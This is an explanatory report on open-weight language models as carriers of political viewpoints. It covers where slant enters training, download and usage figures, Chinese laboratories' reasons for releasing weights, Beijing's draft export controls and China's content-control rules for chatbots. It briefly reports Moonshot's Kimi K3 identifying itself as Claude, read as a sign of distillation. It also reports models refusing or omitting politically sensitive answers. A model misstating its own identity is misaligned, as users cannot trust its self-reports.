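# Open-weight AI models as carriers of political and cultural viewpoints, and government programmes to build regional alternatives

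## What open weights are and where a political viewpoint can sit in a model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The best known are large language models, the kind of system that writes the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these systems about history, borders and governments every day, and researchers and officials want to know whether the answers reflect the outlook of the country or company that trained the model. Any such outlook spreads with each copy of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Some governments have responded by funding or commissioning national models for their own language, culture or values. Officials often call these models "sovereign".

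### Open weights, closed services and open source

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in that calculation. Small models have under a billion. The largest Chinese open model released in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). That article is a Chinese news summary of figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

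Training adjusts a model's weights automatically, over many steps, to bring its predictions closer to the training text. The resulting weights make the model more likely to produce some sentences than others, but the file contains no line about Taiwan or Tibet that a critic could look up. Researchers mostly study these tendencies by asking the model questions and reading its answers. The same weights and input give nearly the same probabilities whether the model runs in Geneva or Hangzhou.

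With a closed service, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models work this way. The company can change the model at any time, and the company or its government can cut customers off. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, mentions a brief ban in the summer of 2026 on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 from outside the United States. Neither a developer nor a government can cut off a copy on someone else's machine in this way. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, define open weights mainly by this practical difference, that whoever downloads the weights can run the model outside the developer's app or API and adapt it to new uses.

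The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires a fully open-source model to come with its training code as well as its weights. Developers must also release the training data or, where the law forbids that, a full account of it. Few developers do all this. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Meta's Llama among the open-weight families, and gives OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, as an example of open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases its analysts checked included the data recipe that the definition requires. People often say "open source" when they mean open weights, particularly Chinese officials and newspapers.

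The Open Source Initiative argues that outsiders struggle to identify when and where a bias entered a model if developers withhold the training code and copies of the model saved partway through training. Without details of the training data, they also cannot fully assess its quality or diversity. A researcher may therefore be able to show that a model repeats a government's account of an event, but not whether the developer trained it to do so on purpose or it picked up the account from ordinary web pages.

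### One question on its way to an answer

When a user asks a chatbot "Is Taiwan a country?", several things can shape the reply.

A political viewpoint can first enter a model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. If most of the Chinese-language pages in that text call Taiwan a province of China, the model will tend to do the same when it continues a Chinese sentence about Taiwan. It may continue an English sentence differently, because the English pages differ. This can happen without anyone intending it. A developer can also steer the model at this stage by leaving pages out, since a model trained on little text about an event has little to draw on later.

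Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant. The developer trains the model on sample conversations and rewards it for replies that human raters or other programs score highly. If the samples decline the Taiwan question or answer it with a government's formula, the model learns to do the same. Chinese developers do this work under legal duties about political content. Some samples may come from another company's model, a practice known as distillation, and the new model can pick up the other model's habits. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, note that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has identified itself as Claude when asked what it is, which they read as a hint of distillation. If they are right, a model's slant may have started with a company other than the one that released it.

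The operator, whoever runs the model for the public, can also introduce a viewpoint. Operators usually place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question. One line telling the model to stay neutral on disputed territories, or to follow a particular government's usage, can change the reply to the Taiwan question without changing the weights. Many operators also attach a web search, so the reply draws on the pages the search returns.

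Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check each question going in and each answer coming out, and they can block either one. A filter can even remove an answer from the screen while the model is still writing it.

Pretraining and post-training both shape the weights, so a downloaded copy carries the effects of both. It ordinarily doesn't include the operator's instructions, search tool or filters. Some releases include a default instruction in an accompanying file, but the new operator can read and delete it. A journalist who tests a company's app and a researcher who tests the same company's weights on a university computer are therefore testing different things, and both can be right when their results disagree. If the app refuses a question about Taiwan and the bare copy answers it, the refusal probably came from something the operator added. If both refuse, the weights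 are the likelier cause.

A copy of a model can also change after it leaves the developer. People use one company's release as a base for their own models. They can give it continued pretraining, which means further training on new text, often in a local language, or redo parts of the post-training. Marcus argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that users can run and post-train an open-weight model but cannot rework it nearly as much as full open source would allow. Many people adapt models anyway. Hugging Face (2026) found that the share of downloads attributed to independent developers, many of whom compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. A user in Nairobi or Jakarta may therefore be running a third party's altered version of a Chinese or American model, and testing the original would only partly show what that user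 will read.

### Four forms of slant

Political slant here means a consistent tendency to favour one government, ideology or position, so one odd answer does not establish it. Each study measures slant in its own way, so percentages from different studies are rarely directly comparable. Much of the difference depends on which of four forms of slant the researchers looked for. The examples below are invented.

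Refusal is the plainest form a political viewpoint takes in a model. For example, a user asks how many people died when the Chinese army cleared the protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and the model replies that it cannot discuss the matter. Refusals are easy to count, but a count alone can mislead because some models decline anything that looks like politics. A tester also needs to check whether the same model declines a comparable question about another country's army.

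In omission, the model answers the question but leaves something out. Asked for the main events of 1989 in China, it might describe inflation and economic policy without mentioning the protests. Every sentence in that answer may be true, so to detect the omission, someone has to list in advance what a full answer should contain, and people can disagree about what belongs on the list.

A reply is an endorsement if it presents a government's official position as the model's own, for example by stating that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. A reply that attributes this position to Beijing and also gives Taipei's position is not an endorsement, even if it uses many of the same words. Automatic scoring can easily miss that difference.

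The last form can appear without a political question. A user might ask a model to polish a travel brochure that mentions Tibet, and the model might change the name to "Xizang", which Beijing promotes in English. An American counterpart would be changing "Gulf of Mexico" to "Gulf of America" in a fishing report. Official vocabulary is probably the hardest slant to find, because most test sets consist of openly political questions. It may also reach people who would never ask a chatbot about sovereignty.

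### What the adoption figures count

Open models now have a very large audience, and Chinese ones lead it on most measures. The measures count quite different things, however.

The most quoted measure is the number of downloads from Hugging Face. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and found 1.15 billion cumulative downloads for Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. The Chinese total overtook the American one in the summer of 2025. A "download" is any request to the server for a model's files, so an automated software test that fetches the same model every night is counted every time, while a bank that copies the model once and serves a million customers from its own machines is counted once. Lambert and Brand accept that this distorts the totals, but find that the other usage data they could get show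 the same trend.

The trend in downloads of Chinese open models is much more certain than their level. Meinhardt and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers 15.8%. A table for 2025 in The Decoder, an AI news site, gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%, but it covers only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, puts the Chinese share at 41%. For Qwen alone, Rai reports more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, whereas Lambert and Brand had counted 942 million over the family's whole history up to March. Fast growth may explain some of that gap, and the choice of which models to include probably explains much of the rest. The highest figure, over 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models worldwide, comes from China's industry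 ministry and appears in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily (人民日报).

Counts of derivatives, the models that other people build on a base model, vary in the same way. Alibaba told Rai in August that Qwen had more than 300,000. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's autumn figures, gives the number as just over 170,000.

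Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion for only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. Many very small models are classifiers and similar tools that sort text and don't hold conversations. The models that attract political news coverage are mostly very large. Few people have the hardware to run them, and most users reach them through a service run by someone else.

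Token counts from OpenRouter, a company that gives software developers access to many models through a single API, are a closer measure of actual use. Models on the platform processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111 trillion of these, and the other three, all American, processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The article notes that the figures exclude traffic through vendors' own APIs, other cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps, so they are not shares of the world market. They also include closed models, although Mozilla found that eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, seven of them Chinese.

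A third kind of figure concerns quality. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale that allows comparison of older and newer models. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

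The gap varies by index. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for cybersecurity. A delay of a few months matters little for most everyday purposes, which helps explain why so many developers accept it in exchange for a free model they control.

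None of these figures measures political influence. Rai describes download and derivative counts as one measure of influence in the AI race between the United States and China, which is fair in a commercial sense because they show whose technology developers choose to build on. But OpenRouter counts a token used to repair a spreadsheet the same as one used to discuss Taiwan. Neither download counts nor capability index scores show whether anyone asked the model a political question, which altered version they were using, or whether they believed the answer.

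### Motive, content, reach and effect

The claim that China is spreading its worldview by releasing capable models for free raises four questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. In public debate about open models, people often infer the spread of a worldview directly from the releases. The term "soft power", which means influence gained by attraction rather than by force or payment, makes this inference easy.

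Laws, budgets, business plans and statements by the people involved are evidence of why a company or government released a model. Tests can assess the content of its output, preferably using the weights as well as the app, and should state the form of slant. Adoption figures help show how widely people use the model, but the politically important use is by people who ask it about politics or read text it generated. Only studies that compare people's opinions with and without exposure to the model can show whether it changes anyone's mind.

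The motive for building or releasing a model, the slant of its answers and its influence on users don't always match. A company may release a model purely to win customers for its cloud business, but the model may still repeat official positions because of how the company trained it. A ministry may fund a model openly to counter a neighbouring country's narrative, but hardly anyone may use it. A popular model may give slanted answers that its users disregard.

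## Chinese laboratories: why they give their models away

China's best-known open models come from companies. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, makes its money mainly from online shopping and cloud computing. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are younger firms that specialise in AI. Training a leading open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million by one estimate, and a company that lets anyone download the result gives up some of its chance to charge for it. The companies still have fairly strong commercial reasons to open their models, so doing so does not by itself show that they want influence for China instead of revenue.

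### Five explanations and a rejected sixth

Kotasthane and colleagues at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, collect five explanations for the releases and argue that several may be true at once.

Giving models away may cost Chinese laboratories less than it appears to. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025. That figure excludes the cost of R1's base model, and it is far below the $200 million that the same paper gives for a leading open model in 2026. Still, Chinese developers do save money by using designs that activate only a fraction of the weights for each query and by learning from one another's published models. American companies and the White House also accuse several of them of distilling American models on a large scale. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, puts Chinese spending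 on training at less than a tenth of what the top American companies spend.

Prestige is another explanation. R1's release wiped roughly $1 trillion off technology shares and suggested to foreign governments that they could do without American suppliers. Kotasthane and colleagues see no evidence that the Chinese party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. In their account, DeepSeek first won praise abroad, and officials then saw that the praise could be useful.

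Free models also hurt competitors. Once a free model is good enough for most business tasks, it limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for access to their closed models, even if those are better. Lee says Chinese laboratories share their models because they "cannot win on a closed-source basis."

State-backed capital makes losses easier to bear. Provincial governments issue vouchers that cover 20 to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training a model, and controls on moving money abroad keep household savings in state banks, which can then lend cheaply. Cheap money attracted many developers, and by early 2026 China's internet regulator had registered 820 language models. Kotasthane and colleagues compare this with solar panels and electric cars, where Chinese firms overbuilt and prices collapsed. In such a market, a company may open its model because hardly anyone would pay for it anyway.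 Explaining open release by subsidies implies that it is expensive, which conflicts with the explanation that training is cheap, but a company can have both low costs and subsidies.

The remaining explanation is that free models help companies sell other products. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) calls Qwen a funnel into Alibaba Cloud, which rents out the computers that models run on. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of that growth to developers who build on free Qwen models, although the figure doesn't separate those customers from the rest. They add that wider use of AI abroad should raise demand for Chinese chips, data centres and solar panels. Most of that benefit would go to companies other than the laboratories, so it better explains why a government would favour free models than why a laboratory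 would release them.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject a sixth explanation, that Chinese companies publish their weights so others can run the models because American limits on chip exports leave them unable to serve many customers themselves. The theory is plausible because a company can train a model with a fixed stock of chips, but serving a popular one takes more chips with every new user. They answer that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity and that older chips can handle most of this work. They add that if shortage were the cause, the companies with the fewest chips would release the most open models. Alibaba, which has the largest cloud in China, releases the most, and Meta opened its Llama models without facing any export controls.

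This is a good argument against shortage as the general cause, but it is weaker for a start-up without its own cloud. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists limited access to chips among start-ups' reasons for giving models away, because it makes it hard to serve users while training the next model. The spare capacity may also be in the wrong place. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity. The unused capacity helps a laboratory in Beijing only if the chips there suit its model.

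### What the founders say

Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, comes closest to denying a commercial motive. In a 2024 interview he said that "open source is more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earns respect. He wanted DeepSeek to reach the technical frontier and help a whole ecosystem grow, not make a quick profit. But he also made a business case for openness, arguing that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. DeepSeek could do without quick profits because it grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang also runs, which manages about $8 billion according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

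In March 2024, when Moonshot's Kimi models were still closed, its founder Yang Zhilin expected closed development to win because talent and capital gather there. He said that a company with the leading model would very likely be irrational to open it, but that laggards might open theirs to stir things up. By August 2025 Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K2, and when an interviewer asked whether openness was a belief or a market manoeuvre, Yang called it a mix of both. He didn't think opening the weights improved the base model, but he said it could bring in customers, and gave the example of a start-up that trains a specialised legal assistant on top of K2.

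Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, expects open models to raise demand for AI and therefore for the computing that Alibaba sells. In February 2026 he said that companies that only develop models struggle to earn money from open ones, unlike companies such as Alibaba that also own the cloud and the applications. Zixuan Li, product director at Z.ai, similarly told Reddit users that his company hopes open models will enlarge the market for its paid services to businesses.

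None of these men mentions spreading Chinese political views, but this is weak evidence because an executive with that aim would be unlikely to tell foreign customers. Yang's 2024 remark deserves more weight than the others because he had no release to defend at the time. He treated openness as a matter of market position, and Moonshot's later change of course fits what he said. Kotasthane and colleagues describe smaller Chinese start-ups that tried to sell access to closed models and then had to switch to open ones.

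### A release decision in numbers

A simple calculation can show when a release is evidence of a motive other than money. Suppose that a company opens a model if

S + G + V > R

where R is the revenue it gives up by publishing the weights, S is the added sales it expects of other products, G is state support that depends on publishing, and V is the value it puts on influence for its own sake. The numbers below are illustrative, in millions of dollars.

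| Illustrative case | Revenue given up (R) | Added sales (S) | State support (G) | Value of influence (V) needed to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 100 | 130 | 10 | None |
| Start-up with a leading model | 100 | 60 | 10 | More than 30 |
| The same start-up once rivals give away similar models | 40 | 45 | 10 | None |

The cloud company gains 140 and gives up 100, so it opens the model even if it cares nothing for influence. It would also open the model if it cared a great deal, so an outsider can't infer anything about V from the release. The start-up with a leading model gains only 70 against the same 100, so if it opens the model anyway, influence must be worth more than 30 to it. In the last row, the start-up values influence as much as before, but its rivals now give away models that are nearly as good. It has little revenue left to lose, so the commercial gain is again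 enough reason to open the model.

Outsiders rarely know such figures well. If the start-up's added sales could be anywhere from 20 to 100, the result ranges from a shortfall of 70 to a surplus of 10, and the release no longer proves that the company wanted influence. The company's motive also depends on what it expected to earn. A firm that opens a model and loses money may just have been too optimistic, as firms often are in an investment boom.

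Even a clear shortfall would not establish an ideological motive, because V covers several things. It includes national pride and engineers' respect for Liang, except where that respect brings in recruits or investors. It would also include a wish to make foreigners see Taiwan as Beijing does. Only that wish is what people fear when they say that a model carries a worldview.

Among the real companies, Alibaba looks most like the one in the first row. Moonshot probably gives up less than it seems to. The licence of its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access has tripled since the release. Webster points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, which means many people who could download K3 for free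 will still pay someone to run it. Openness also helps a young company find staff, investors and customers. Luong's example is MiniMax, which raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and whose share price doubled on the first day.

DeepSeek is the hardest to classify. Liang's remarks and the hedge fund behind him suggest a V above zero, though he says he values respect. His own motives may matter less in future, since DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026 from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and investors on that scale normally want a return.

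State support belongs in G only if it depends on openness. Kotasthane and colleagues describe the provincial vouchers as help with training costs and mention no condition about publishing weights, but Luong reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions specifically in open-source AI. If those grants were large enough, a company could open its models to please officials without sharing any of their aims.

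### What the government made of the companies' success

The Chinese government's 2017 national AI plan already encouraged open source. Luong traces the policy to the domestic aims of getting AI into wide use across the economy and relying less on foreign software. Webster notes that the plan's drafters could not have had today's language models in mind.

Chinese diplomacy around open models grew after R1. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, Geopolitechs reported. A year later the organisation had been set up with 29 countries, and President Xi Jinping spoke at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called on countries to encourage open source and sharing, and in his next point asked for AI that is "secure and controllable". He promised developing countries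 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years, cooperation centres with six groupings such as the African Union, and a Chinese AI weather-warning system in 30 countries.

The training offer is modest, at a thousand places a year for the whole developing world. By Sharma's account, the telecoms company Huawei alone has promised to train 300,000 Pakistanis and another 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, wants to see a broader range of countries join the new organisation before she believes in it. She sees a rare opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology, but notes that its earlier attempts to found such bodies have not been very successful.

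Xi said that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the uniqueness of national cultures. He was presenting China as a protector of other countries' values rather than asking them to adopt Chinese ones. Johanna Costigan, in the same DigiChina forum, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own model. *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, calls AI an international public good and compares building on Chinese open weights to owning a house instead of renting a room in someone else's.

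Such texts present company releases as a national policy of generosity, so readers may well assume that the policy caused the releases. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke, and DigiChina describes the timing as seemingly coordinated. It may have been, but a company can time an announcement to please officials or to reach journalists who are already in town, and neither motive would explain why it decided to open the model.

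### The debate over restricting releases

While Xi praised openness, his officials were discussing whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced models. These closed-door talks had been going on since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led them, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part. Industry participants reportedly warned the regulators that tighter controls would limit adoption abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The government and the companies therefore wanted somewhat different things, which is a reason to consider their motives separately.

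In August 2026 Kotasthane and colleagues predicted gradual restrictions from about late 2028. They reasoned that Beijing would wait until a few large companies dominated the industry at home, foreign customers were locked in, and further free releases would do little more to push down American prices. Ten weeks later, on 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The draft covers the weights and source code of large models above a performance threshold, which it doesn't specify. *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* (Saillofest, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that puts the threshold at 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten models.

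The draft has large, apparently deliberate gaps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, or technology already in the public domain, and that it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft is stricter about data. China would ban exports of large models trained on what it classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

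Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, while the ministries took comments until 15 November. Within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had obtained the right to release and license their models overseas, according to a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is letting the outflow continue for now but making clear that it can stop it.

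The proposed licence requirement for exporting the best open models suggests that Beijing's main aim is not to spread its views abroad through them. The commerce ministry gave misuse as one reason, including AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, and the rules on data suggest a fear of leaks. Political reach could still be a welcome side effect, because the draft would leave most smaller models free to export. People download those far more often, and a small model can repeat an official position as easily as a large one.

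### Values, dependence and Western text

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told Hollywood filmmakers in a talk that models carry values as films do, Gardels reports in *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. Ng said that when someone asks a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, the answer will reflect the values of the country the model comes from, so getting a model into wide use is a great source of soft power.

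Ng's comparison holds even if Chinese developers have no ideological motive. Film studios wanted to sell tickets, and their films could spread American ideas without anyone at the studio intending it. A Chinese developer interested only in cloud sales could likewise spread the official positions that regulations require it to build into its models.

The comparison with film is weaker on exposure, because everyone who watches a film gets its story, while the people who see a model's account of Tiananmen are mostly those who ask for it. Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses use models for questions like "Where is my order?" and seldom for anything Beijing considers sensitive. Developers can also retrain an open model, which a cinema audience cannot do with a film. Lee doubts that China is a special case. He told Gardels that models everywhere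 will reflect local taboos, such as criticism of the Party in China, race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in the Islamic world. Yaqiu Wang, a free-expression researcher at the University of Chicago, calls comparisons between Chinese censorship and American restrictions a false equivalence, because the Chinese rules come from the state and cannot be appealed.

Giving models away can also be a source of soft power in itself. Kevin Xu, a technology investor, argues that a company or country that shares its technology freely and shows others how to build it wins attention and a lasting brand. People might then think better of China whatever answers its models give about Taiwan. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, treat open models as an increasingly important source of soft power for the Chinese and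 American governments, and find that both call for such models in their AI action plans.

Sharma thinks people arguing about the weights and their content overlook the larger prize for China, which is dependence on the supplier. She points to Huawei, which used cheap state credit to equip telephone networks across the developing world. Many governments feared that Beijing would spy through the equipment, but she notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor used for state espionage. China gained power anyway, because its customers could not easily replace what they had installed. Even the United States has struggled to remove Chinese equipment from its rural networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for the job, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

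Sharma concedes that a file of weights is different, because the owner can copy it and keep it forever. She expects dependence to come from the next release, which only the laboratory can supply, and from the chips, cloud services and trained engineers that gather around a family of models. The "sovereign" system in Malaysia's short-lived 2025 announcement, for instance, combined DeepSeek with Huawei chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on their hardware on the day it came out.

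Sharma acknowledges that there is little evidence of lock-in so far. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry that can switch to an American model next quarter hasn't committed to a supplier. Her argument also doesn't refute Ng's. A country that returns to the same laboratory for every new model receives whatever that laboratory has trained into each one. Ng makes a similar point about dependence, warning that American companies are coming to rely on a Chinese supply chain.

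Chinese models might also spread Western ideas. James Wang, an investor in AI companies, told ChinaFile that "the data everyone uses is largely the same", and much of the text on the open web is in English. Distillation would strengthen the effect. Kotasthane and colleagues cite research in which Moonshot's Kimi K2 resembled a Claude model in how it used software tools more closely than some Claude models resemble each other. If such habits pass between models, attitudes might too. A Chinese model might then answer much as an American one does on subjects that Chinese regulators leave alone, such as how to raise a child or whether to obey one's parents.

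The premise about data is doubtful, though. Luong reports that, according to China's National Data Administration, Chinese-language data make up 60 to 80% of the training data for most domestic models. That figure may not apply to the models that foreigners download, and text in Chinese can come from Taipei or a translated American novel as well as the People's Daily. Similar habits with software tools are also weak evidence of similar opinions about parents.

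## China's content rules and a test with 145 political questions

Chinese developers must follow rules on political content whatever their reasons for releasing a model. The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven central government bodies issued them jointly, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, enforces them.

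Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability, along with obscenity, ethnic hatred and false information. It doesn't mention Tiananmen or Taiwan, so developers have to judge for themselves which answers would break it.

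### From training data to public launch

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out the practical detail of China's content rules. It builds on a technical document from February 2024, and its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax. Regulators and outside testers can use it to assess services.

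A company preparing a chatbot must first check a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset, and drop the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". That label covers 29 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, gender discrimination and breach of copyright. A foreign news site that often reports on Chinese dissidents could fail this check. The company must also filter the text it keeps and combine any foreign material with Chinese material in what the standard calls a reasonable proportion.

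Next the company trains the model to avoid risky answers and tests it with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these risks fall under "socialist core values", and each of the eight needs at least 50 questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of every listed risk, so a model asked 2,000 questions could give up to 200 bad answers and still pass.

The 90% rule applies to a model's output before any other processing. A company can't meet it by filtering the answers of a noncompliant model, so the training has to change the weights.

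The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". The company therefore can't make the model refuse every question about Chinese politics. The model must give acceptable answers to some of them, which pushes the company towards answers that leave out sensitive facts or endorse the official position.

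Once the service is running, the company must screen what users type and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter prohibited content. The standard describes a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which companies should update every week. Georgetown University's CSET, the American research centre that translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing hard and releasing models quickly.

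Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this covers most public chatbots, which must file before launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes how the process worked in 2024. It is by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, who interviewed Chinese lawyers with experience of the process.

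Companies usually began with an ordinary algorithm registration, which was largely a formality. For a public product, the authorities then asked for a much more demanding large-model filing. The company submitted a self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gave provincial officials accounts to test the model. If the officials disliked the answers, the company retrained the model and resubmitted it, sometimes several times.

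Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argued that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until the model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan for services that reach the large-model filing. One told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but it can't launch in the meantime. The procedure was changing from month to month, so a company filing in 2026 may find it different.

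The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that companies had completed filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months. Another 955 apps and features had gone through a lighter registration with local offices, for products that call a model already on file. Each app must tell users which filed model it uses and show its number.

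Providers also have duties after launch. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter. Article 19 requires the provider to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors. Penalties under Article 21 range from a warning to suspension of the service, and other laws allow criminal charges in serious cases.

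*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, PNAS Nexus, February 2026) provides some evidence of enforcement. It cites a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. The CAC also ran a campaign against the abuse of AI from April to July 2025. The CAC reported that, as a result, the start-up BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic text.

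### Weights published only for download

The Measures don't mention published weights. Article 2 limits them to services for the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 counts access through an API as a service. On a plain reading, a laboratory that only uploads weights to Hugging Face doesn't have to file, but a company that uses the same weights in a public chatbot in China does. Pan and Xu say the Measures require approval of every Chinese model before release, which goes further than the text.

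Many Chinese models may never have needed a filing. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that only about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed one. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, and Bit Wise points out that these institutions may never have intended to offer a public service.

In a case from February 2025, a court also put responsibility on the company running the service. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court held a platform liable under the Measures after its users generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The platform had modified an open-source model, offered it directly to users and profited from the results. The case was about copyright, and the court didn't have to decide what obligations the original developer of an open model has.

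The exemption probably makes little difference to the best-known models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also serve the Chinese public, so they need a version that satisfies the regulator. They could train a separate version for foreigners, but this would cost extra and might anger officials. Webster observes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights at release. The Measures don't cover an American company that hosts one of these models for American customers, and the company can retrain the model.

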